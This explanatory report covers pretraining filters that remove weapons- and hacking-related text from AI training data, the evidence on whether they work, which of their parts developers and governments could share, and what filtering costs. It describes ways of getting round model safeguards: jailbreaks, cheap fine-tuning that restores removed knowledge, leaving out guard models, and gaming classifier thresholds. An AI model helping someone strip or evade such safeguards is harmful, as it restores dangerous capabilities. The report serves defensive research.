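# Sharing pretraining hazard filters between AI developers and governments

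## What is a pretraining hazard filter, and what can be shared of it?

A pretraining hazard filter is a procedure for finding and removing dangerous documents in an AI model's training text before training starts. These documents mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and, more recently, hacking. In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI said it had removed cyber-related data from the training material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose parameters it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Most developers that filter build their filters alone and in private. Whether companies and government institutes could pool them depends on what a filter consists of, because some parts reveal much more than others.

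Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The developer adjusts the model's parameters until it is good at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous collection of text (a corpus). A model that becomes good at predicting virology papers learns some virology, even though nobody selected the individual facts. In later stages, called post-training, the developer teaches the model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

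Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reviews the evidence that this protection is fragile. Users can get around refusals with jailbreaks (prompts written for that purpose) or remove them with fine-tuning, a short round of further training. "Unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model, tend to fail after a few steps of fine-tuning. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company cannot add protections or revoke access once such a model is released. These weaknesses make it appealing never to teach a model the hazardous material. *Deep Ignorance*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that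 a model that does not know how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason why publishing a model's weights is acceptable, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

### A blocklist, a classifier and a threshold

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's account, describes one filter in unusual detail. The filter targeted published biology closely related to weapons knowledge, as a stand-in for the weapons knowledge itself. The researchers took the boundary from WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), a public test that comes with a set of papers its makers sorted into hazardous-by-proxy and ordinary biology.

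The filter first checks each document against a blocklist. To build the list, the team had a language model extract scientific keywords from 15,231 papers on the hazardous side, then check each keyword again in isolation. They kept a term only if hazardous-side papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. A plain text search counts those terms in every document, and any document with fewer than two goes straight into the training set. About 92% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main corpus did. The search runs on ordinary processors and takes very little computation.

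Counting terms also flags harmless documents, since a vaccine trial or a news story about bird flu can easily contain two. The flagged documents therefore go to a hazard classifier, here a small language model called ModernBERT-Large, which the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them hazardous. Nearly all the expert-sorted examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on papers may not recognise the same content in another form. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added labelled web pages. The classifier gives each flagged document a score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the document is hazardous. It scores long documents in pieces, and one high-scoring piece is enough for the whole document to count as hazardous.

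The filter removes any document that the classifier scores above a set threshold. O'Brien and colleagues chose a strict threshold of 0.0105, which removes a document if the classifier puts its chance of being hazardous at even about 1%. In the final stage of their pretraining, which used higher-quality text with a lot of science in it, removing everything the blocklist flagged took out 9.36% of the documents. With the classifier, the figure was 4.96% at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at 0.5. Building and running the whole filter added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

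Some filters work differently. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried six ways of scoring documents, from matching a list of CBRN names to having a large model judge each document against written rules. They chose one small classifier with a threshold of 0.939, because adding a second check did not improve the result. Comparing this threshold with the other team's 0.0105 does not show which filter is stricter, because each classifier has its own scale. Rathi and Radford remove individual words and phrases rather than whole documents, since risky lines are often a small part of an otherwise harmless document.

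### Deployment classifiers

A hazard classifier is easy to confuse with a deployment classifier, which checks users' prompts or the model's answers while the model is in use, because the two can use almost the same technology. Chen and colleagues based their filter on the method behind Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) cites as an example of checking prompts and answers. The Forum, an industry-funded non-profit through which large US developers share safety information, classes data filtering separately, among measures that limit what a model is able to do.

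In practice, the protection from a deployment classifier is easier to lose than the protection from a pretraining filter. A deployment classifier covers only the traffic that passes through it, and *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported an 11-month gap in such coverage. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifier out. A pretraining filter is applied once, and its effect is part of the weights they download.

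One drawback of a pretraining filter is that correcting it means training the model again, whereas a company can adjust a deployment classifier overnight or lift it for a vetted virologist. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text that a user pastes into the prompt, which O'Brien and colleagues found their filtered models could do quite well. O'Brien (2026) has since warned that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models.

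### Why most of what a filter removes may be harmless

Two numbers describe how well a filter sorts. *Recall* is the share of all hazardous documents that the filter removes. *Precision* is the share of the removed documents that really are hazardous:

recall = hazardous documents removed ÷ all hazardous documents

precision = hazardous documents removed ÷ all documents removed

A third number, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake.

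Suppose a corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 are hazardous, and a filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 95 hazardous documents and misses 5. It also removes 1% of the 999,900 harmless documents, or 9,999. The developer therefore removes 10,094 documents, of which only 95 are hazardous, a precision of 0.94%. Even a reasonably good filter can have precision this low when hazardous documents are so rare, because a small error rate on the harmless documents produces far more false positives than true positives.

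A second classifier can raise precision. If it has the same two rates and checks only those 10,094 documents, it removes about 90 of the 95 hazardous documents and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 47%, while recall falls from 95% to about 90% because a document is now removed only if both classifiers flag it. But the second classifier probably makes more mistakes than this assumes, because the harmless documents that reach it are the ones that look hazardous. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it would remove about 1,000 harmless documents, and precision would be only about 8%.

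The same effect makes published scores hard to interpret. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02% on its labelled test set, but over a third of the test documents were hazardous, a much larger share than in any ordinary web corpus. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the main corpus. If one document in a thousand there were truly hazardous (an invented figure, since nobody has published the real one), precision would be about 1%.

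Lowering the threshold raises recall but also removes more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues that while labels are imperfect, a developer must either leave in some dangerous documents or remove some useful ones. Labels will be imperfect, in part because web text comes in many languages and whether a passage is harmful depends on its context, two difficulties that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately leaned towards removing too much.

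### The parts that could change hands

A company can use the same filter for more than one model. OpenAI, for example, reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o on the training data for its gpt-oss models. Organisations can also share parts of a filter without sharing all of it. The table lists these parts from least to most revealing. The order is a judgement, and a couple of the placements are arguable.

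| Part | What the recipient gains | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Evidence of which methods work and how much harmless text they cost | Blind spots, if the results break errors down by topic |
| Labelling guidelines | A common definition of "hazardous", so that different teams' labels agree | Which topics experts worry about most |
| Thresholds | A tested starting point for trading recall against precision | Little alone; together with the classifier, how to keep a text just under the line |
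| Scoring service (documents go in, scores come back) | Use of a classifier without possession of it | Access to the scores, with which an outsider could rank documents by hazard until someone cuts the connection |
| Classifier weights | Private, unlimited scoring, and the freedom to retrain | A permanent tool for finding hazardous documents in any pile of text |
| Blocklist | A cheap first stage that people can read and correct | The names of worrying agents and techniques, in plain words |
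| Labelled hazard data | The means to build, test and adapt a filter of one's own | The hazardous documents themselves, already collected and sorted |

Developers have published little even of the information in the top row. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several frontier developers' statements about filtering and found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how, or how much. EleutherAI attributes developers' silence about pretraining to competition and fear of copyright suits. If that is right, the obstacle to sharing test results is commercial and has little to do with weapons.

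Anyone with good labelling guidelines and access to a strong model already has a slow, expensive filter. In tests at Anthropic, the classifier that scored best on artificial examples was a large general-purpose model prompted only with a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful. It was too expensive for Chen and colleagues to run over a whole corpus, and it did worse on real training documents than on the artificial ones. They suspect that the definition of harm is too subtle to convey by simple prompting and that a classifier learns it better from labelled examples, which would be a reason to share more than guidelines.

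By contrast, a threshold such as 0.0105 is useful only with the scoring service or the weights of the classifier it was set for. Even then, the recipient may want a different balance between removing hazardous text and keeping harmless text.

The blocklist could be more or less risky to share, depending on who wrote it. An attacker would learn nothing from the random sample of 100 terms that O'Brien and colleagues published from their list, which includes "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis". WMDP did not release the keyword list used to sort its papers. A list from people who work on weapons would contain names that are not obvious to outsiders, and unlike a classifier's weights, it could be read without running any software.

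Classifier weights also carry a risk of censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the methods that remove pathogen protocols can remove a historical event or a political viewpoint just as well. It also warns that whoever filters a public dataset shapes the models that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing. A careful recipient of a filter would want to check what it removes, but a proper check requires labelled examples, which the filter's owner will be most reluctant to share.

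That reluctance has good grounds. Labelled hazard data is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. The documents may be scattered over the public web, but a labelled dataset collects them and confirms that they are relevant. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data, more than computing power, may become the bottleneck for someone trying to retrain a filtered model, and they note that WMDP, a fairly harmless proxy, cost over $200,000 to make. The computing can be very cheap. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work on protein sequences instead of text, then fine-tuned the models on what they had removed. For the largest model, about $80 of chip time restored the lost performance. A leak of labelled hazard data would therefore give away the expensive part. EleutherAI says it could be fairly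 open only because its data was a proxy, and it still withheld the documents that its filter had removed. But secrecy also makes filters harder to test. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents on which to test their classifiers, so they had a language model write some.

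## How well do hazard filters work, and would one developer's filter serve another?

The benefit of sharing filters is limited by how well the filters work. Published experiments, nearly all on small models, show that filtering can keep a model from learning a subject while leaving the rest of its knowledge largely intact. Results conflict on how easily someone can restore the missing knowledge, and on whether filtering also works in the large models that companies release. Whether one developer's filter would work on another's data is still mostly guesswork.

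### What filtering takes out of a model

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough public experiment. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). One model trained on the unfiltered corpus, and another on the corpus without the documents that the blocklist had flagged. A third trained like the second, except that its final stage included flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. The filtered models repeated part of their text to reach the same total, because training on less text would also lower a model's scores.

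The team measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP, which have four options each. Always picking the longest option gets 46% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so the team removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. That left 868 questions. In a harder version with 1,076 questions, the team measured the probability the model gave each answer without showing it the options together. The filtered models scored at chance on the harder version and far below the unfiltered model on the 868 questions. They showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

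There was little to remove, though. The researchers trained only until a model could answer half of the public WMDP questions, barely more than it would get right by always choosing the longest answer.

At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues filtered for all four kinds of CBRN weapons and got a smaller effect. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents in each. On artificial test documents, the small classifier they chose had an F1 score of 0.94, and the large general-purpose model that was too expensive to use scored 0.96. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number:

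F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. Like precision, F1 depends heavily on how common hazardous documents are in the test set. The filter in the earlier worked example would have an F1 of about 0.97 on a test set that is half hazardous, but about 0.02 on that example's corpus, where one document in 10,000 was hazardous. An F1 of 0.94 on artificial documents is therefore weak evidence of how much harmless text a classifier would remove from a real corpus.

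The trained models are better evidence. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which Anthropic reports as a 33% reduction. A drop of 2.9 points can be a 33% reduction because a model that knows nothing still gets 25% of four-option questions right. Only the part above 25% reflects knowledge:

without the filter: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance

with the filter: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance

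reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 33%

A student who knew 11.6% of the answers and guessed the rest would average 33.7%, and a student who knew 7.7% would average 30.8%. The percentage reduction is sensitive to small errors because it is calculated by dividing by only 8.7 points. Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each score. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%, which would still leave more than half of the measured knowledge.

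Part of the difference between the two teams probably comes from how much text each was willing to lose. O'Brien and colleagues leaned towards removing too much, while Chen and colleagues picked a threshold at which none of their tests of harmless abilities showed a significant drop.

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from WMDP's papers, and Chen and colleagues generated harmful documents from WMDP questions to compare their classifiers. Both teams then tested their models on WMDP's questions. Their results show what a filter can do when its builders and the benchmark's creators largely agree on what is hazardous, but a company that borrows a filter can't count on that agreement.

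### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

The most important test of a filter for an open-weight model is how much hazardous knowledge the model has after someone retrains it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their filtered models on WMDP's hazardous-side papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. (A step is one adjustment of the parameters after a small batch of text.) Earlier methods for suppressing knowledge in a finished model had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models learned something from the fine-tuning, but according to O'Brien's summary they still knew much less than the unfiltered model.

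Fine-tuning on harmless data can also undo a safeguard. Filtered models fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text had no more hazardous knowledge than before. The same fine-tuning quickly undid "circuit breaking", the strongest alternative to filtering that the researchers tested, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text.

To measure how vulnerable the filtered models were to text pasted into the prompt, the team had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers classed as hazardous, then gave the filtered models each question with its abstract. The models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to the filter fixed this, but no defense the team tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning the model with supplying the abstract.

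In 2025 the team thought that giving a model the text of a relevant paper would usually help an attacker little, since anyone who could find the paper could read it without a model. O'Brien has since changed his mind and worries that the 2025 paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He points out that he knows how to code but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same logic, a model that can search for papers and work through them might help someone who already has the papers.

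Maiwald and colleagues' protein models resisted fine-tuning less well. These models treat a protein as a string of letters and learn by filling in hidden letters. The team trained them at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and removed nested sets of proteins from the training data. The widest set covered all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest covered only viruses that infect humans.

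One test compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. Removing viral proteins from the largest model's training data lowered the correlation by an average of 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for others. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the loss for the influenza family was only 0.018.

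Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then made even the largest model perform as well as its counterpart trained on unfiltered data. The fine-tuning used at most 1.4 billion tokens and cost between $47 and $79 in chip time.

Price doesn't explain why the text models held out better. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single fine-tuning run in the O'Brien team's experiment would cost about $50. For similar money, the attacker got a full recovery in the protein model and a partial one in the text model. (Maiwald and colleagues go further and say that less than $100 would reverse the text safeguard, which doesn't quite fit O'Brien's account of the results.) Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap:

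- **The attacker's data.** Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned on the very sequences they had removed. The text attackers used a collection of papers that was tiny compared with the roughly 35 million documents the blocklist had flagged, though many of those were harmless.
- **The amount of training.** The protein attack used up to four or five times as many tokens, although a letter in a protein and a fragment of a word are hardly equivalent.
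- **The test.** One of the main protein tests was filling in hidden letters, exactly what the fine-tuning had practised. The text models trained on papers and then had to answer questions.
- **The labels.** Public databases record which virus each protein comes from, so an attacker can assemble the data without much expertise. Hazardous text needs someone to find it and recognise it.

If protein models are easier to restore than text models mainly because of the data attackers have, a leaked set of labelled hazard data could make a text model about as easy to restore.

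Research on DNA models also suggests that filtering is fragile. Evo 2 is an open-weight DNA model whose developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. The AI company Scale studied such models with several universities and non-profits, and reports that harmful knowledge may persist in them and that common techniques can recover it.

### Whether filters still work in large models

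Filtering had more effect on larger models in Rathi and Radford's experiments, although a larger model might be expected to work around the gaps in its training data. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, trying to remove medicine while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology. They then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model did. For the largest model, it would need about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computing when they removed individual words and phrases, and about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. With both methods, the fraction was smaller for larger models.

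Word-level filtering also preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering when both removed the same amount of medical knowledge. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions. Word-level filtering made their free-form answers to consumer health questions about ten times less likely to be correct, and document filtering had a milder effect.

Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. They also cite a 2026 study by Roland and colleagues that found the trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

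These figures all compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. But the filtered protein models still improved at viral tasks as they grew, though more slowly. A very large filtered model could therefore contain more knowledge of a dangerous subject than a small unfiltered one, and the risk of misuse depends more on how much a model contains than on how far it falls behind an unfiltered model of the same size.

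OpenAI's experience with larger models was less favourable. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused its older CBRN filters for gpt-oss and also cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and did the same with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, and they concluded that filtering had not brought "easy wins".

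That comparison is weaker evidence against filtering than it sounds, because it can't isolate the effect of the CBRN filter. Unlike the pairs at Anthropic, the two models were not otherwise identical. The known difference in their data was the halving, which is much milder than filtering. A fact that appears in 50 papers will probably still appear in about 25 after half the papers are removed at random.

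Another OpenAI result may be more worrying. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars who trains gpt-oss further on biology problems and gives it a web browser. Even though gpt-oss's training data had been filtered, the resulting model did about as well on average across four outside biology tests as o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time.

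O'Brien wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's negative results were hard to reconcile with the positive results from his own team and from Anthropic, and he called for more open research on pretraining. He has since become more pessimistic, and now expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable.

Anthropic has also decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. It found that narrow filters had small effects and expected broad ones to remove too much ordinary science. It has not published figures for that later work, so outsiders can't tell how hard it tried or how large a loss it would have accepted.

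The newest case, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a much larger model, with roughly 3 trillion parameters. It is only partly a test of pretraining filters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. According to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the text used in a later stage of training and from the practice tasks that the model learned from by trial and error. On the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, the score fell from 90.5% to 81.0%.

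Removing the data doubled the failure rate, but the model still succeeded about four times in five. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reported that the model also beat its predecessor. O'Brien thinks the reduction looks weak. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that anyone can now download the model.

No one knows how well a proper pretraining filter would work on a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The largest matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered models whose size is public are the 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues, which are about 1/400 the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cost of undoing a filter might rise with model size. In the protein experiments, it rose roughly in proportion to size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If that trend continued, which is a big assumption, restoring a 3-trillion-parameter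 model would take about $50,000 to $80,000 of chip time. That might be too expensive for a lone amateur, but not for a government or a well-funded group.

### One developer's filter on another's corpus

OpenAI's reuse of its GPT-4o filters for gpt-oss is the closest thing to a published case of transfer. It shows that a company can find old filters worth running on a new model's data. But both datasets belonged to OpenAI, which presumably collected and formatted them in similar ways. OpenAI also has not published how many hazardous documents the reused filters missed or how much harmless text they removed.

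Anthropic's experiment gives a reason for caution about sharing filters. When Chen and colleagues used the large general-purpose model to recheck what their small classifier had flagged, models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained without any filter. The team suspects a distribution shift, in which the real documents differed from the artificial ones. They were working within one company and knew both the classifier and the corpus. If the filter were shared, the borrower would know less about the classifier and the lender would know less about the corpus.

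A borrowed filter would probably fail most visibly on text in other languages. The published sample of the O'Brien team's blocklist consists of English scientific terms, so a Chinese or Russian article on the same subject could pass without the classifier checking it. The blocklist would still flag some of these articles, because scientists in every language use Latin species names and standard gene symbols. But the borrower would have to translate the blocklist and then test whether the classifier, which learned from labelled examples, works in the new language.

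A classifier trained on papers, lectures and web pages may also be unreliable on scanned books, laboratory spreadsheets, forum threads or computer code. Cybersecurity is likely to be harder to filter than biology, because a program that attacks a system can look a lot like one that tests it. Word-level filters label tokens, and developers split text into tokens differently, so the borrower would have to map every label onto its own tokens.

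A filter that catches the same share of hazardous documents in two developers' corpora can still remove much more useful text from one than from the other. In the earlier example, the filter removed 9,999 harmless documents from a general corpus of 1,000,000. Suppose the developer of a scientific model runs the same filter over 1,000,000 biology papers, 10,000 of them hazardous. Recall is still 95%, but harmless biology papers are harder to distinguish from hazardous documents than harmless web pages are, so the false-positive rate is 10% instead of 1%. (All these figures are invented.) The filter now removes 9,500 hazardous papers and 99,000 harmless ones. Its precision is about 9%, up from about 1%, but it removes about ten times as much useful text. The scientific developer would want a higher threshold and would need labelled papers from its own corpus to choose one sensibly.

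Definitions of hazard may be the hardest thing to transfer. Maiwald and colleagues found in their 650-million-parameter models that filtering mostly affected the virus families they had removed and had little effect on the rest. That precision is useful, but it also means that a developer who adopts another's filter is protected only against roughly the hazards the filter was built to remove. The O'Brien team's filter, for example, covers only biology, so it isn't designed to catch nerve agents, radiological devices or malware. Even within biology, two governments, or a government and a company, could define hazards differently, and a classifier's weights don't include a readable account of the definition its makers used.

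There is also some evidence that an imperfect filter can still be useful. Rathi and Radford found that labelling errors make filtering less effective, but that a developer training with enough compute can make up for much of this by lowering the threshold. They also found that a word-level classifier, unlike a document-level one, can become more accurate than the weak labels it learns from. A borrower might therefore use another developer's filter to label its own corpus, then train a better filter on those labels. However, Rathi and Radford's results are for medical text, which is common on the web and fairly easy to recognise, while weapons-relevant text is rare and harder to recognise.

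No developer has published a test in which it ran another developer's filter over its own corpus and trained a model on the filtered data. Such a test is feasible, at least at the scale of existing research, because outside researchers could start from the filtering code and models that O'Brien and colleagues have released.

An inexpensive first test would not require training any models. Two developers, A and B, would each run both filters over both corpora, and experts would label a sample of documents under one set of guidelines. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, the experts would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen documents to find one. They should instead concentrate on documents where the two filters disagree or where a score falls just under the threshold, and then correct the totals for this uneven sampling. The testers could also plant known hazardous documents in copies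 of both corpora, in several languages and formats, and count how many each filter finds.

The second stage would train matched models on different versions of B's corpus:

| Version of B's corpus | What the trained model would show |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | How much hazardous knowledge there was to learn |
| As many documents removed at random as A's filter removes | Whether losing that much text matters in itself |
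| Filtered with B's own filter | What a home-made filter achieves |
| Filtered with A's filter, unchanged | Whether the blocklist, classifier and threshold transfer as they are |
| Filtered with A's filter after retraining on a few thousand labelled documents from B | Whether a little local data is enough to fix what breaks |

All five models should train on the same number of tokens. The testers should repeat each run several times, which Maiwald and colleagues could not afford to do, and use at least two model sizes to see whether the differences grow with size. The exam questions should come from a source that neither A nor B used to build its filter. Otherwise the test would favour the developer whose definition of hazard was closer to the exam. The testers should also fine-tune each model on hazardous text and test it with the relevant passage in the prompt, since a borrowed filter could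 match the developer's own at release and still be easier to undo.

The result would also indicate which parts of a filter are worth sharing. If A's unmodified filter did nearly as well as B's own, B might need only access to a scoring service. If it worked only after retraining, B would need labelled examples from its own corpus and clear guidelines for labelling them. If it failed even then, developers would do better to exchange methods and test results and keep building their own filters.

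## Why do smaller open-weight developers depend on shared filters?

A large AI company can afford to build its own filter and can add other safeguards around its model in case the filter fails. A small developer that publishes its model's weights may be unable to do either. It would benefit a lot from a shared filter, but so far only parts of one are available.

### The safeguards that disappear on release

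A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It identifies which of a general set of safety measures for advanced AI stop working once anyone can download the weights. Identity checks, restrictions on prompts and answers, and oversight of where people use the model all fail, because they require the developer to control the connection between the user and the model. The developer can't see what people do with the downloaded model or trace an attack back to anyone. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anybody switch to it.

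An open-weight developer can publish a deployment classifier, often called a guard model, along with the model. Anyone who has the weights can leave the guard model out, though Tse and colleagues think it still prevents some accidents and deters unskilled attackers. Users can also remove refusal training, and the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* notes that modified text models without safeguards are already widespread.

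Filtering hazardous content out of pretraining data makes it harder to give a model that knowledge later, though experiments disagree about how much harder. Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defenses an open-weight developer has, but note that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which capabilities. A small team therefore can't just look up what to remove.

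An open-weight developer has to get its filter right before release, because it can't change the copies people already have. Mistakes also matter more as open models improve. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind frontier models, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025.

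Many small developers fine-tune a base model that someone else trained, so they don't need a pretraining filter. They inherit the effects of whatever the base model's maker removed from the training data or left in. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rest on a few base models, a single flaw can spread to all of them. The benefits of a good filter would spread in the same way, so the makers of those base models need one most.

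### What it costs to run a filter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs among the reasons large datasets are hard to filter. A filter is expensive to build but fairly cheap to run.

To run a hazard classifier, a developer passes the corpus through it. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which gives a simple estimate:

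operations ≈ 2 × classifier parameters × tokens

Take a classifier with 400 million parameters, about the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens:

2 × (4 × 10⁸) × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²¹ operations

(8 × 10²¹) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) = 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 5,600 hours

One modern AI chip can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Eighty chips would finish the job in about three days, at a cost of about $11,000 if renting a chip costs an assumed $2 an hour.

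The $11,000 estimate is probably too low for a first attempt, because filtering is slower in practice. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, to filter a corpus of roughly 550 billion tokens. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take about 52,000 chip-hours and cost about $105,000, even though the team used a blocklist so that most documents didn't have to go through the classifier. The chips were presumably idle for much of the run while waiting for data, and a developer with good engineers could do better.

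Either figure is small compared with the cost of training a large model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, since the computer also has to work out how to correct the model. If the classifier reads the corpus once and the model trains on it once, the number of tokens cancels out:

filtering ÷ training ≈ classifier parameters ÷ (3 × model parameters)

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the 400-million-parameter classifier would add about 13% to the training computation. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger US open-weight model, which uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token. For Beam, the same classifier would add about 0.6%. Filtering therefore adds proportionally more computation for people who train small models. A blocklist that passes only 8% of the text to the classifier would remove most of that disadvantage,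 reducing the 13% to about 1%.

Beam also suggests that computing power isn't always what a developer lacks. Reflection AI used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for one stage of training. Its pretraining filters removed duplicate text, personal data and "not safe for work" content. The company describes no filter for weapons knowledge, and it leaves harm-specific detection for future models.

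Filters for offensive text probably can't replace hazard filters. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but less well for general tendencies such as toxicity.

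### What it costs to build one

To build a filter, a developer first needs experts who can decide which documents are hazardous. A microbiologist can recognise a paper about growing a virus, but may not know which details have held back would-be weapon-makers. Many of the people who do know work for governments, often under secrecy rules, so a start-up can't easily hire them.

Labelling documents takes experts a lot of time. If two experts each read 10,000 documents, spend five minutes on each one and charge $150 an hour (all invented figures), the work takes about 1,670 hours and costs about $250,000. That cost is close to WMDP's, and the resulting set is about a twentieth the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues used.

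The finished labels are an information hazard, so a team that holds them needs secure storage, access rules, and legal advice on whether it may keep or share the documents. It also needs red-teamers to attack the safeguard and find its weaknesses, and hazardous text for them to fine-tune the model on. To measure the filter's effect, the developer has to train a second model without it, which would double the training bill at full scale.

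| Cost | What it grows with | What sharing would change |
|---|---|---|
| Running the classifier | Size of the corpus | Little, since each developer has its own text to score |
| Expert judgement and labels | Number of hazards covered | Developers pay once between them instead of once each |
| Secure handling | Sensitivity of the labels | A custodian takes on most of it, if developers receive only scores or a classifier |
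| Legal advice | Number of countries involved | Less about holding the documents, more about the sharing itself |
| Red-teaming the filter | Number of versions | Mostly a shared cost |
| Setting a threshold and testing the finished model | Each developer's corpus and model | Little |

A filter costs as much to build for a small model as for a large one. If a filter cost $1 million to build (an invented figure), it would take a fifth of a $5 million training budget but only a thousandth of a $1 billion budget. Ten small developers could split the cost and pay $100,000 each, plus the cost of adapting the filter to their own data. Sharing would therefore mostly reduce the building cost, which is the one small developers are least able to pay.

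Developers who train on the same public corpus could also share some of the running cost if one organisation filtered the corpus and published the result. But anyone could then find the removed documents by comparing the filtered copy with the original. Removing a lot of harmless text too would hide the hazardous documents better, though every developer who used the filtered copy would lose that harmless text.

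### What a small developer can get today

*Deep Ignorance* is the closest thing to a free hazard filter for pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues released:

- their code for filtering and testing
- the text collections for both stages of training
- a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models, some filtered, some with other safeguards and one with neither

The filter's developers withheld the documents it removed, and the paper's main text does not list the trained classifier or the complete blocklist among the releases. A developer without them could build its own versions for biology, since the paper explains the method and researchers can apply to WMDP's makers for its set of hazardous biology papers. For chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer would have to start almost from scratch.

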